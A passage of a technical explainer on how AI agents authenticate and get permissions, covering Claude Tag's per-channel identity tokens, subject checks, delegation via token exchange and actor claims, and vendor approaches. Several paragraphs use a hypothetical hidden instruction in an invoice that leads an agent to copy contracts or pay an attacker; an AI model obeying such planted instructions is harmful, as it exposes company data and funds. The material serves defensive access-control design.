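On least privilege, NIST points to newer standards such as Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed permissions than ordinary scopes. An agent could use it to request permission for a single $100 payment to one supplier. The article doesn't explain how a system would derive those details from Alice's request, a step Kasselman and colleagues also leave out of their draft.

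## What happens when an agent signs in as itself?

An agent with its own account doesn't need to use anyone else's permissions, but an administrator has to choose the account's permissions before anyone sends it a request. Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack, works this way. People give it tasks by typing @Claude in a Slack channel. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* announced the product on June 23, 2026, and it is still in public beta.

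In a channel, Claude Tag posts as the Claude app, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App, and queries a database under a service account created by an administrator. Some of these connections rely on stored keys. For cloud providers and a company's internal systems, Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes an alternative (now called Federated agent access) in which Anthropic signs an identity token for the agent and the company's system checks it. This reverses the federation Anthropic offers to programs that call its models.

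### The token, claim by claim

Anthropic's *Identity token reference* gives a sample token for a request from a Slack channel to a company's internal gateway. The long IDs are shortened here.

| Claim | Value in the sample | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | identity.anthropic.com/agents | Anthropic's token service, under the same name for every customer |
| `sub` | `wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/org_01Hx…/agent/cagt_01Mz…` | One agent in one organization |
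| `aud` | gateway.example.com | The system that should accept the token |
| `iat` | 1756600000 | The time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `nbf` | 15 seconds before issue | The earliest moment at which the token is valid |
| `exp` | 600 seconds after issue | The end of the token's ten-minute life |
| `jti` | MX4KT2R7WBH5QZ3NDJ6PVA25FC | This token alone |
| `tenant` | org_01Hx… | The organization, repeated from the subject |
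| `agent_id` | cagt_01Mz… | The agent, repeated from the subject |
| `profile_id` | capp_01Qw… | The bundle, meaning the administrator's named set of connections, that this connection belongs to |
| `platform` | slack | The service that the request came from |
| `slack_workspace_id` | T01HX7RQKPZT | The company's Slack workspace |
| `slack_channel_id` | C01MZ4KVNXRT | The channel in which Claude is working |

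In this token, "agent" means Claude's identity in one Slack channel. A company that uses Claude Tag in 40 channels has 40 agents, all running the same software. If someone deletes a channel and creates another with the same name, the new channel's agent gets a new ID. GitHub's permanent ID numbers serve the same purpose.

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), published the day after the launch, described a single identity shared by all public channels in a workspace. The token reference instead gives each channel its own agent, and it is the better guide for administrators writing token rules.

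When Claude makes several requests to the same gateway from one session, it reuses one token for about five minutes. The gateway receives the same token ID repeatedly, so it can't treat a repeated ID as a sign of theft. Cloud providers and authorization servers receive each token only once because they exchange it for a credential of their own.

The token has no claim about the person who made the request, and no groups, roles or scopes. Any limit on what the agent can do has to come from the system that receives the token, or from the list of connections an administrator has made available in the channel.

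### Why the subject check is essential

Anthropic tells receivers to check a token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry time, and to confirm that its subject is one of the company's own agents. Standard software libraries can do the first four checks, although many check the issuer and audience only if a developer configures them to. The developer has to write the subject check.

Suppose a company, Acme, lets Claude Tag use an AWS role but forgets the subject check. An agent at another company, Bolt, also gets tokens with Anthropic's signature and issuer name, and every Claude Tag token for AWS has the same audience, `sts.amazonaws.com`. A fresh token from Bolt's agent would therefore pass the first four checks, and AWS would treat that agent as Acme's. Datadog's researchers used the same missing check to enter AWS accounts with tokens from their own GitHub job.

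A more specific audience doesn't keep other customers' agents out. In Google Cloud, the audience is the full name of the customer's identity provider, the configuration entry that accepts Anthropic's tokens. But Claude Tag uses whatever name an administrator types into its settings, so an administrator at Bolt could enter Acme's. Anthropic's *Connect a Google Cloud identity* warns that if Acme sets no attribute condition, every other Claude Tag customer's agents can authenticate. Google Cloud doesn't require a condition here.

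### Accepting one agent or all of them

An administrator can write the subject check in two ways. At Google Cloud, an exact condition for one agent looks like this:

`assertion.sub == "wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/org_01Hx…/agent/cagt_01Mz…"`

A prefix condition tests only the beginning of the subject:

`assertion.sub.startsWith("wimse://identity.anthropic.com/org/org_01Hx…/agent/")`

Suppose the exact condition lists only the agent in Acme's accounts channel. The two conditions then have these results:

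| Agent that presents a token | Exact condition | Prefix condition |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts channel's agent | Accepts | Accepts |
| The marketing channel's agent at Acme | Refuses | Accepts |
| The agent of an Acme channel that someone creates next month | Refuses | Accepts |
| The accounts channel's agent after someone deletes and recreates the channel | Refuses until the administrator adds the new ID | Accepts |
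| Any agent at Bolt | Refuses | Refuses |

The prefix has to include the slash after the organization's ID. Without it, the pattern could match a longer ID that starts with the same characters, as with DataDog and DatadogHello. Anthropic's IDs never contain a slash, so the full prefix can match only one organization.

Anthropic calls the exact form the strongest and the prefix form the minimum. The exact form takes more work because Claude Tag's settings pages don't show agent IDs, so an administrator has to find them in logs. Anthropic's sample gateway makes this fairly easy because, according to Anthropic, it rejects any agent that isn't on its list and logs the full subject so that the operator can add it. On Google Cloud, an administrator can also compromise by accepting the whole organization in the condition but granting permissions only to particular agents.

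Even if a new channel passes a prefix condition, Anthropic issues a token only if an administrator has applied the connection to that channel, either directly or through its workspace. If Acme applied its Google Cloud connection only to the accounts channel, an agent in a new channel couldn't get a token for Google Cloud. But if Acme applied the connection to the whole workspace, the agent could get a token that passes the prefix condition, and whoever created the channel would have extended access to company data, perhaps without knowing it.

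### Four systems that can accept the token

Anthropic supports four kinds of receiver, which differ in what they do with the token and in how much help an administrator gets testing the subject check.

| Receiver | What it does with the token | How the administrator can test the subject check |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway (a service that the company runs in front of its internal systems) | Checks the token itself, then forwards the request with a credential that the company holds | An automatic test confirms that the gateway refuses a token from another organization |
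| AWS role | Exchanges it for temporary AWS credentials | The administrator can paste the trust policy into a checking tool |
| Google Cloud identity | Exchanges it for a Google Cloud access token | No test in Claude Tag's settings, where the administrator ticks a box to confirm the condition |
| The company's own OAuth authorization server | Exchanges it for an access token to the company's services | No test in Claude Tag's settings, where the administrator ticks a box to confirm the check |

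In each case, a component outside the model's reach handles the token and attaches the resulting credential to the agent's request.

The service that receives the token is responsible for the agent's permissions. On AWS, they come from the role the agent assumes. On Google Cloud, an administrator can grant them to one agent, to all the organization's agents, or to a service account that the agent uses.

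An authorization server can grant an agent a scope even though the agent's identity token doesn't contain one. Anthropic's *Connect an authorization server* describes the request, which uses an existing OAuth format called the JWT bearer grant. The request contains the identity token and can also include a scope and the address of the service the agent is trying to use. The server determines what the agent may do, for example by looking up the agent's ID, and returns an access token.

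The administrator enters the scope once, when setting up the connection. Claude Tag then sends the same scope whether someone asks it to list invoices or make a payment. The scope limits the agent's access, but not to what each task needs.

### Permissions follow the channel

Suppose Alice's agent is Claude Tag, working in a channel named #accounts that also includes her colleague Ben. The company lets Ben read invoices, but not read contracts or make payments. He asks the agent what discount the supplier's contract gives the company.

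1. The model decides to look up the contract.
2. Anthropic issues a token whose subject is the #accounts agent.
3. The contract system makes the five checks, and the token passes all of them.
4. The system looks up the agent's permissions, finds that it may read contracts, and returns the document.
5. Claude posts the discount in the thread, where everyone in the channel can read it.

The contract system may well have a rule that keeps Ben out, but it can't apply it because nothing in the token shows that he asked. Alice, who isn't allowed to read contracts either, could get the same answer.

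| Who signs in | Read invoices | Read contracts | Largest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | No | $500 |
| Ben | Yes | No | None |
| The agent, whoever asks | Yes | Yes | $200 |

Ben can use the agent to read contracts and pay suppliers up to $200. Alice can also use it to read contracts, but she has to make any payment above $200 herself.

Anthropic intends this. It writes that what Claude can do "never changes based on who asked," and it tells users that Claude can summarize a document in a channel for someone whose own account can't open it. The June article gives the example of a channel member who asks Claude to read a code repository they can't access, and calls this "unusual" but necessary for agents that work with a whole team.

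Two people's requests can share a token. Anthropic lets anyone in the channel redirect a task by replying in its thread. If Alice starts a task and Ben adds an instruction two minutes later, Claude may send both requests to a gateway with the same token. Even if the gateway recorded every token ID, it couldn't distinguish Alice's request from Ben's.

### Why Anthropic gives the agent its own access

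One reason Anthropic's June article gives is that several people can steer the same task. In its example, Jordan asks in a channel for a summary of the work left before a product launch. Sam then tells Claude to add some vendor quotes, and Claude posts one combined summary. If Claude had to act as one of them, it could use Jordan's permissions for a file that only Sam may read, or the reverse. Anthropic argues that no choice of person would be right every time.

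Another reason is that the agent also works when nobody is present. A member can set up a routine, a task that Claude runs on a schedule or when something happens, such as a change to a repository. The person who set it up may have logged off long before it runs. This is the absent-user problem that Otsuka and colleagues found in OAuth. An agent with its own account doesn't need a user's approval, and a routine keeps working even if its creator leaves the company and loses her account.

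Anthropic also wanted to keep personal accounts out of shared channels. If Claude used Alice's email account in #accounts, Ben might be able to ask it about her messages. When Claude has only its own accounts, no one in the channel can use it to reach her mailbox. An administrator can also end the agent's access everywhere by revoking one identity, without searching dozens of employees' accounts.

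This protection depends on how the administrator connects each tool. Tenable, a security company, reports that for connectors such as Google Drive, Claude Tag reuses the OAuth credential of the administrator who set them up. If she signs in with her everyday account, the channel can reach the same files as her account. To avoid this, she would need to create a separate account for Claude.

Scheduled work is the strongest reason to give an agent its own identity, since there may be no user whose authority it could reasonably use. When several people steer Claude in a channel, it shouldn't always act as one of them, but that doesn't justify withholding all information about who asked from the receiving system.

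### What the critics object to

Three companies that sell access-control or agent-security products have publicly criticized this model. They have a commercial interest in doing so, but most of their objections follow from Anthropic's own description of the product.

Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* agrees that a shared agent should have its own identity. It objects mainly to standing privilege, meaning access that persists between tasks. An administrator decides what Claude can reach in a channel, and that decision lasts until someone changes it. Curity wants access to expire when a task ends and the system to evaluate each request afresh.

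A federated connection partly solves this problem, because the company doesn't store a long-lived key with Anthropic and each identity token lasts only ten minutes. But the agent can get a new token whenever it needs one, so its permission remains after a token expires. If the #accounts agent is allowed to read contracts, it can read them at any time, even when nobody has asked about one.

Federated connections support a company's existing gateway or authorization server as receivers, two of the four types available, so Curity's other complaint, that Claude Tag's controls don't work with either, isn't true of these connections. A gateway can evaluate every request separately, as Curity recommends. It could refuse payments at night or all requests from a particular channel, but it couldn't refuse a request because Ben made it.

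The missing requester is the harder problem. *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) calls the result authorization laundering and describes it as a confused deputy problem. Whether that description fits depends on what the company meant to allow. Ben has permission to ask if the administrator decided that everyone in #accounts may learn what is in the contracts. But if she thought she was giving access only to the agent, he has bypassed the company's rules, perhaps without knowing it.

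Borah points out that adding someone to a Slack channel has become an access decision. People add colleagues to channels to let them follow a discussion, usually without asking whoever manages the contract system.

Logging the agent's actions doesn't fully solve this. For most services, the log shows only Claude's account. Borah writes that an investigator can match it with an Anthropic log that records who requested each task, but Anthropic's current documentation contradicts this: "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked." Pull requests still link to the Slack thread they came from, and each routine shows who created it. Customers on the Enterprise plan can also read full session transcripts if they have enabled the interface for them.

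In *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent*, Girouard proposes instead that when a person requests work, the agent should get a short-lived credential limited to what that person may access. If Ben asked about the contract, the agent would have no permission to open it. The agent would use its own identity only for scheduled work. Girouard works at Keycard, which sells such a system.

Under this design, an agent that follows malicious instructions in a document or chat message could also reach less data. Suppose invoice 1042 contains a hidden instruction to copy every contract. Claude Tag's own account could read the contracts, but an agent limited to Alice's access could not. Replacing the agent's permissions with the user's doesn't always reduce the damage, though. An agent using Alice's authority could pay an attacker $500, while the agent's own account is limited to $200.

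Girouard acknowledges that the design takes more work, because each person has to authorize the agent for each system. A channel of 20 people who use five systems could need 100 grants. She also concedes that an agent serving a whole channel should usually have its own identity.

Adding the requester to Claude Tag's token wouldn't fully solve the problem either. When Claude posts in another channel, it adds a line such as "on behalf of @jordan", but that line names whoever last addressed Claude in the thread, who may not have given the instruction that led to the post. Girouard also explains that Slack identifies a message's sender to an application but doesn't supply a credential that other systems can check. Someone has to maintain a reliable match between each Slack user and their account in the contract system.

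An agent that reads a document with the right person's permission may still show it to the wrong people, because everyone in the channel can see Claude's answer. Girouard therefore treats reading data and posting it as separate decisions. Her sample agent doesn't check whether everyone in the channel is allowed to see an answer, and she writes that she hasn't seen any company demonstrate such a check while people join and leave.

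### What a company can do about it

The simplest remedy is to give the agent less access. Anthropic suggests setting each channel's permissions to suit its least-privileged member. In #accounts, the agent would lose access to contracts and payments because Ben can't access either. The company could then create a private channel for the few people who may read contracts and connect the contract system only there. This works as long as the membership stays accurate, but the agent becomes less useful as a channel grows. However, Anthropic says in the same article that teams get the most from Claude when they give it generous access from the start.

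On the Enterprise plan, Anthropic also lets administrators restrict Claude Tag to people with certain roles. If someone without one of those roles replies in another person's thread, Claude can read the reply as background but doesn't act on it as a request. The restriction doesn't cover automated posts, so Claude can still respond to a bot or workflow whose message includes @Claude. It also controls only whether someone may use Claude, so Ben can ask for either everything the channel's agent can do or nothing.

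For private work, Alice can send Claude a one-to-one direct message. If she has connected her own Claude account, Claude uses her connectors and can reach only what her accounts can reach. The services record most of its actions under her name, although pull requests still come from the Claude GitHub App. The company's federated connections belong to the channel agents, so they don't work in these messages. If the invoice system accepts only tokens from those connections, Alice would need another way to connect to it. In a group direct message, Claude uses its own accounts, as it does in a channel.

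Since September 24, 2026, according to *Claude Tag*, a page of notes on a personal website, Claude has also been able to use a person's own connectors in a channel. Anthropic describes a user who asks for a free half hour in her calendar:

1. She posts the request in the channel.
2. Claude shows her a prompt that nobody else can see, asking whether it may use her connectors.
3. She allows it and chooses to review the results.
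4. Claude reads her calendar with her permissions and shows her the free slot.
5. She approves the result, and Claude posts it in the thread.

If a colleague makes the same request, Claude can offer to use his calendar but not hers. Routines can't use personal connectors. She can also let Claude post without a review, in which case an automated check, which Anthropic calls "a screen, not a guarantee," holds back results that look sensitive. It doesn't test whether the other people in the channel are allowed to see them.

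Personal connectors let Claude reach things that the channel's agent can't, without reducing that agent's access. Ben can still ask about the contract because Claude can open it with the channel's access and doesn't need his.

Anthropic has announced a feature that would address his case by allowing an action only if both the channel's settings and the requesting person's permissions allow it. Alice could then use the agent to read invoices and pay up to $200, but not to read contracts, while Ben could use it only to read invoices. Anthropic also plans to let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. Borah noted in August that neither feature had been released, and advised companies to set permissions as if the first didn't exist.

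### The same choice on other platforms

Google Cloud's Agent Identity gives an agent running on Google's platform its own SPIFFE name. Administrators grant permissions to that name much as they would to a service account. When the agent acts on its own authority, Google Cloud checks the agent's permissions, not those of the person who made the request.

Google Cloud gives an identity to a deployed agent, whereas Anthropic gives one to Claude in a particular channel. A Google Cloud agent that served both the accounts and marketing teams would have the same permissions for both, unless the company deployed it twice. Google Cloud protects better against token theft because it ties the agent's access tokens to a certificate, while Claude Tag sends a bearer token to a gateway. The certificate wouldn't help with Ben's request, because he can ask the agent a question without stealing a token.

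SEP-1933, Workload Identity Federation, is a proposed extension to MCP that would let agents sign in to MCP tools in a similar way. An agent's program would present the identity token from its platform and receive an access token for the tool. The developer wouldn't have to store a secret for each tool, and no user would have to be present to log in. If the identity token described only the agent's program, the tool still couldn't tell Alice's request from Ben's.

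## How can a token name both the user and the agent?

If a token names both Alice and her agent, the payment system can apply rules about each of them, and its log can show that the agent made a payment for her. Many agents instead present a token that names only the user. The payment may still go through, but the system can't tell from the token that an agent made it, so the log may show only Alice.

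### Three possible log entries for one payment

Suppose the agent pays $100 for invoice 1042, and a month later an auditor asks who made the payment. The payment system's log might contain any of these entries, depending on the token:

| How the agent signed in | Log entry | What the auditor can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| As itself | `agent=accounts-agent paid=$100 invoice=1042` | Who asked the agent to do it |
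| As Alice (impersonation) | `user=alice paid=$100 invoice=1042` | Whether Alice or a program made the payment |
| For Alice (delegation) | `user=alice agent=accounts-agent paid=$100 invoice=1042` | Whether Alice asked for this particular payment |

*RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the standard definitions of impersonation and delegation. An agent that impersonates a user has the user's rights within some context, and the receiving system can't distinguish between them. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the system can identify it as the user's representative.

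*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind OIDC, reports that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it. If an agent paid some invoices twice, staff with delegation entries, which name both the user and the agent, could search for the agent's name and list everything it had paid. Impersonation entries name only the user, so staff would have to ask the user, Alice, which payments she had made herself.

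A delegation entry is also limited as evidence. If a hidden instruction in invoice 1042 led to the payment, the entry would look the same, because the agent would still be using Alice's authority.

An agent can impersonate a user without getting all of the user's permissions. Jones and colleagues note that an impersonation token can be limited in scope or time, or to a single use. But the payment system can't apply the agent's own $200 limit if the token doesn't show that an agent is involved.

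### Exchanging two tokens for one

RFC 8693, published in 2020, defines token exchange, the request format that OpenAI uses for workloads. OpenAI uses the subject token to identify the workload. For delegation, the subject token identifies the user instead, and the program sends a separate actor token that identifies the agent.

Suppose Alice's company, Acme, runs her agent and gives it a SPIFFE name. A payment would then start like this:

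1. Alice signs in at Acme's login server, and the agent's program receives a signed token about her.
2. The program gets a JWT-SVID from SPIRE, as any other workload would. This is the actor token.
3. The program sends both tokens to Acme's authorization server and states which service it wants to use and with what permissions.
4. The authorization server validates both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Alice.
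5. It returns a new token for the payment system.

The request in step 3 has these main parameters:

| Parameter | Value for Alice's payment | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange | Yes |
| `subject_token` | The token about Alice | Yes |
| `subject_token_type` | The kind of token that is | Yes |
| `actor_token` | The agent's JWT-SVID | No, but without it the result can only be impersonation |
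| `actor_token_type` | JWT | Only with an actor token |
| `audience` | payments.acme.com | No |
| `scope` | `payments.create` | No |

The new token's payload could look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.acme.com",
  "aud": "payments.acme.com",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796461500,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme.com/agents/accounts"
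  }
}
```

Alice is the token's subject, and the actor claim, `act`, names the agent. The payment system validates the token as it would any other. The actor claim only identifies the agent and has no expiry time or audience of its own.

The authorization server doesn't have to return a token that names both the user and the agent, even when it receives a token for each. Jones and colleagues leave that choice to the server's policy. A payment system that needs the agent's name therefore has to refuse tokens without an actor claim.

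The agent's program should also request a token for one service at a time. If the program names several services and several scopes in one request, it asks for every scope at every service. A request for `read` and `create` at both the invoice and payment systems would include permission to create invoices, which the agent doesn't need.

The exchange doesn't link the new token to the old ones. If Alice's original token expires or the company revokes it, the payment token keeps working until its own expiry time, unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on. In this example, it could keep working for at most five minutes.

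### Which agents may act for Alice

In step 4, the authorization server could consult its own list of approved pairs of users and agents. Alternatively, the token about Alice can contain a `may_act` claim that names the party allowed to act for her:

`"may_act": {"sub": "spiffe://acme.com/agents/accounts"}`

If Acme's marketing agent obtains this token and presents it with its own actor token, the authorization server can compare the two names and refuse the request. The claim doesn't limit what the accounts agent may do for Alice, so those limits have to come from the scope and the receiving system.

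The claim is optional, and so is authentication of the program that requests the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that if an authorization server doesn't require this authentication, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

### The IETF draft's consent flow

In the best-practice draft by Kasselman and colleagues, the access token has Alice as the subject and the agent as the client identifier, `client_id`, so the agent doesn't need an actor token. The agent gets the access token through the ordinary OAuth login, in which Alice approves the access in her browser and the agent's program exchanges a temporary code for the token. During the exchange, the program authenticates itself with its workload credential, such as a SPIFFE certificate, instead of a stored client secret.

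The two forms put the user in the same place and the agent in different ones:

| | Token exchange | Consent flow in the IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that names Alice | `sub` | `sub` |
| Claim that names the agent | `act` | `client_id` |
| Source of Alice's authority | A token that already describes her | Her approval in the browser |
| Proof of the agent's identity | The actor token | Its workload credential, when it redeems the code |

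The draft's form is easier to adopt because the standard format for JWT access tokens already includes a client identifier. But McGuinness (2026) objects in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another IETF draft, that a client identifier refers to a registration at the authorization server, and many agents can share one registration. If a company registered a single client for agents in 40 Slack channels, they would all have the same `client_id`. Registering each agent separately avoids this problem, and Kasselman's group already requires a unique name for every agent.

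McGuinness would keep three identities separate: the client that requested the token, the user who gave the authority, and the actor now using it. The actor claim would also have to identify who assigned the agent's name, since two companies might each have an agent called "accounts".

The consent flow requires Alice to be present at the start. If the agent needs further approval later, Kasselman and colleagues say the authorization server has to obtain it directly, for example by sending a notification to her phone. They don't accept a click on "approve" in the agent's own window as authorization. They concede that the existing protocol for such notifications fits poorly when the agent needs approval in the middle of a task.

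### Working out what Alice and the agent may do together

Once a token names two parties, the payment system has two sets of permissions to consider. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) gives a simple rule for combining them. The agent may do only what lies in both sets:

**allowed actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions**

For payments, this means the lower limit applies. Alice may pay up to $500 and the agent up to $200, so the agent may pay up to $200 on Alice's behalf.

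| Request that the agent makes for Alice | Does Alice have permission? | Does the agent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 1042 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay the supplier $100 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay the supplier $300 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read the supplier's contract | No | Yes | Refused |

Under this rule, Alice's colleague Ben could no longer learn what is in a contract by asking the agent. A hidden instruction in invoice 1042 couldn't make the agent copy contracts or use Alice's full $500 limit, but it could still make the agent send $200 to the wrong account.

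Red Hat tested the rule in a demonstration with three users, four agents and five documents. One user, Bob, belongs to the finance and admin departments and can open three of the documents himself. When he uses an agent that has access to finance and engineering, he can open only two, because the agent can't read admin documents. Another agent has access to every department, but it can't show Bob the human resources document because he doesn't have access to it.

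The rule also blocks some work that companies may want. Red Hat's system refuses any request that doesn't name a user, so a scheduled task without a user couldn't run. A member of a Slack channel also couldn't have the agent read a code repository that only the agent can open, which Anthropic intends Claude Tag to allow.

### The receiving system has to enforce the rule

Alice's sample token contains neither the $500 limit nor the $200 limit, so the payment system, or a policy service it consults, has to look up both and apply the lower one. A system that checked only the subject would let the agent pay $500, even though the token correctly named the agent.

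The specifications don't close this gap. Kasselman and colleagues require a service to use both the user's and the agent's identifiers when it decides on a request, but they don't specify how to combine the two sets of permissions. McGuinness's draft leaves each company to decide which actor may act for which user. It recommends, but doesn't require, checking the pair on every request where security matters.

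An authorization server can check some permissions before it issues a token, so it could refuse to issue one with a `contracts.read` scope because Alice doesn't have that permission. The contract system would still have to enforce the scope, and an ordinary scope such as `payments.create` doesn't specify an amount.

In Red Hat's demonstration, a proxy in front of the agents exchanges the user's token, and the document service gets an access decision from a policy engine, so the agents contain no code for either step. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes two separate checks on each request. A SPIFFE certificate identifies the calling service, and a JWT identifies the user and the agent. A thief with a copy of the JWT would still need a valid certificate to connect.

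The certificate in the demonstration belongs to `agent-service`, the gateway in front of all the agents, so the document service can identify the individual agent only from the JWT.

Red Hat's tokens also reverse the standard order, with the agent as the subject and the user in the actor claim. This doesn't change the intersection for one user and one agent. But an outside service that follows Jones and colleagues would interpret the token as a user acting for an agent and log the roles in reverse.

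### How Microsoft, Auth0 and Google name the two parties

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, names the agent in a claim for the client, as the IETF draft does. Microsoft's *agent token claims* lists no actor claim. Entra instead adds numeric codes that a service can use to determine what kind of party the token names. Code 11 means an agent identity, and 13 means a user account that belongs to an agent.

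| Claim | Agent acting for Alice | Agent acting as itself | Agent using its own user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| `oid` (the subject's ID) | Alice | The agent | The agent's user account |
| `idtyp` (the subject's type) | `user` | `app` | `user` |
| `azp` or `appid` (the client) | The agent | The agent | The agent |
| Claim with the permissions | `scp` | `roles` | `scp` |
| `xms_act_fct` (the client's code) | 11 | 11 | 11 |
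| `xms_sub_fct` (the subject's code) | Not listed | 11 | 13 |

A service that reads only `idtyp` would mistake an agent's user account for a person, so it also has to check the subject's code. Entra tokens can also name the agent's parent application, but Microsoft advises services to use that claim only for logging. If a service granted access to the parent, it could let in many agents at once.

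To get a token for Alice, the agent's program sends Entra a token about her and a credential of its own. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* requires Alice's token to name the agent's blueprint (its registration in Entra) as the audience, so Entra rejects a token that she obtained for another service. Entra also checks that the agent's credential comes from the same blueprint and names the agent making the request.

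Auth0, an identity service owned by Okta, uses the actor claim. In one example from Auth0's *Agent Identity in Tokens*, a user signs in through a web application, which then calls an agent. The agent exchanges the user's token for one with these parties:

- The subject is the user.
- The actor is the agent, and the token classifies it as `ai_agent`.
- A second actor claim inside the first names the web application where the request began.

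The feature is in early access. Auth0 labels each party as a user, agent or application only if an administrator turns the labels on for the receiving service, partly because existing services may treat every subject as a person.

Google Cloud gives each agent a SPIFFE name but relies on ordinary OAuth consent when an agent acts for a user at an outside service such as GitHub. According to Google Cloud, its auth manager opens a window where the user signs in and approves the access, then stores the user's access token. The agent authenticates to the auth manager with its SPIFFE name whenever it needs that token.

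According to Google Cloud, its logs show both the user and the agent. GitHub's log may not show the agent, because GitHub doesn't need the agent's SPIFFE name to issue the access token. An investigator might have to match the two logs to find out which agent changed a file. The auth manager also stores the OAuth client's secret, so this arrangement still involves a stored key, but the key no longer has to be in the agent's code.

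### When the company consents for its employees

Individual consent requires each employee to authorize each tool separately, which was the drawback of Girouard's design for Slack agents. An extension to MCP moves the authorization decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees already use to sign in to work applications.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the steps. Suppose Alice's agent runs in an MCP client, and Acme's invoice system is an MCP server.

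1. Alice signs in to the client through Acme's identity provider, and the client keeps the resulting identity token.
2. The client asks the identity provider to exchange it for an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed token for use with the invoice server.
3. The identity provider checks Acme's policy, such as whether Alice belongs to the accounts group. If she isn't allowed to use the server, the client gets no ID-JAG.
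4. The client sends the ID-JAG to the invoice server's authorization server, which validates it.
5. That server returns an access token, and the client calls the invoice system.

Alice sees no consent screen for the invoice server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, the ID-JAG states that "this user, through this client, may reach this MCP server".

 The client may run several agents, and the ID-JAG doesn't have to distinguish between them.

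The identity provider controls which servers Alice can reach, but the invoice system must still determine what she may do there. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server's developers should base those permissions on the token's claims and identify employees by the subject claim. A server can use the email address as a fallback to find an account that existed before the company adopted the extension.

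An administrator can also remove an employee's access in one place, which according to the Model Context Protocol takes effect immediately across all clients. The identity provider can refuse the next ID-JAG at once, but an access token from step 5 may keep working until it expires, unless the invoice server's authorization server is notified of the change.

The extension builds on *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, a draft by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026) that combines token exchange with the JWT bearer grant that Claude Tag also uses. MCP's maintainers declared the extension stable on June 18, 2026, and *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters. On the same day, Okta (2026) announced a beta program that uses the extension to connect Claude to Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase.

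### Where the OpenID Foundation sees gaps

South recommends delegation over impersonation and accepts either an actor claim or a client claim as the place for the agent's name. The paper judges that existing OAuth standards work well when an agent uses several tools inside one company while the user is present. They work less well once the user has left, as Otsuka and colleagues also found. In October 2025, South found no widely used protocol for an agent that serves a group, as Claude Tag does in a Slack channel. The paper describes two further gaps:

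- An agent may need services in several companies that don't share an identity provider.
- It may operate a website through a browser, clicking as the user would. The site then sees the user's own session, so there is no separate token in which to name the agent.

Enterprise-Managed Authorization has since made it easier for an agent to use several companies' services, if they all accept the same identity provider. It doesn't help when the agent works through a browser, because the agent never requests a token there.

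### When one agent passes work to another

South also describes recursive delegation, in which an agent gives part of its task to another agent. Suppose Alice's accounts agent hands the payment to a specialized payments agent. The token can record both by placing one actor claim inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://acme.com/agents/payments",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://acme.com/agents/accounts"
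    }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the payments agent, which is making the request. The inner actor is the accounts agent, which handled the task earlier. Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base its decision only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. The token lists earlier actors for information only.

This can weaken the intersection rule. Suppose the payments agent may pay up to $1,000 because it serves the whole company:

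| Whose limits the payment system applies | Calculation | Most the agent can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and the current actor | The lower of $500 and $1,000 | $500 |
| Alice and both agents | The lowest of $500, $200 and $1,000 | $200 |

Under the standard's rule, the accounts agent could get around its $200 limit by passing the payment on. The authorization server can prevent this by issuing a narrower token at each exchange, but the standard doesn't require it to.

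Red Hat instead evaluates every party in the chain, which keeps the limit at $200 but departs from the standard. It also relies on older entries, and McGuinness cautions that an earlier actor's presence in a newly issued token doesn't mean the issuer authenticated it. Red Hat's reversed order also makes the user the innermost actor, so a service that followed the standard would ignore her permissions.

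Token exchange also doesn't define how to preserve and validate the chain of actors across several exchanges, according to the abstract of a draft on actor chains submitted to the IETF. The draft proposes six variants, which differ in how much of the chain each service can see and whether the service can verify it cryptographically.

Each exchange requires a call to the authorization server, which adds a delay but keeps control in one place. South describes an alternative in which an agent narrows a token and passes it on without contacting the issuer. Two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, allow this. This makes revocation harder because the issuer may have no record of the narrower copies. South suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential, to reduce the damage if revocation comes late.

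### A test of narrower tokens for sub-agents

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a system that narrows access at every step. They assume an attacker fully controls the model's output, then ask what the attacker can do with the agent's credentials.

They first examined the default settings of three frameworks for building agents. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None provided any of the eight protections on their list, which include narrowing permissions at each delegation, tying tokens to a workload and making access decisions outside the model. MCP's authorization specification provided some of them, such as short-lived tokens, but did not narrow permissions from one agent to the next.

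They also compared nine standards and token formats with the same list and found that no single one covered it. Token exchange can record who delegated to whom, but it doesn't tie a token to its holder. SPIFFE can do that, but it doesn't narrow permissions. Their own system, a broker that stands between the agents and the tools, combines the two ideas:

1. Each agent proves its workload identity to the broker.
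2. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the subtask, works only for the receiving agent and expires soon.
3. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting the model and records the chain of delegation.
4. If the broker revokes a token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

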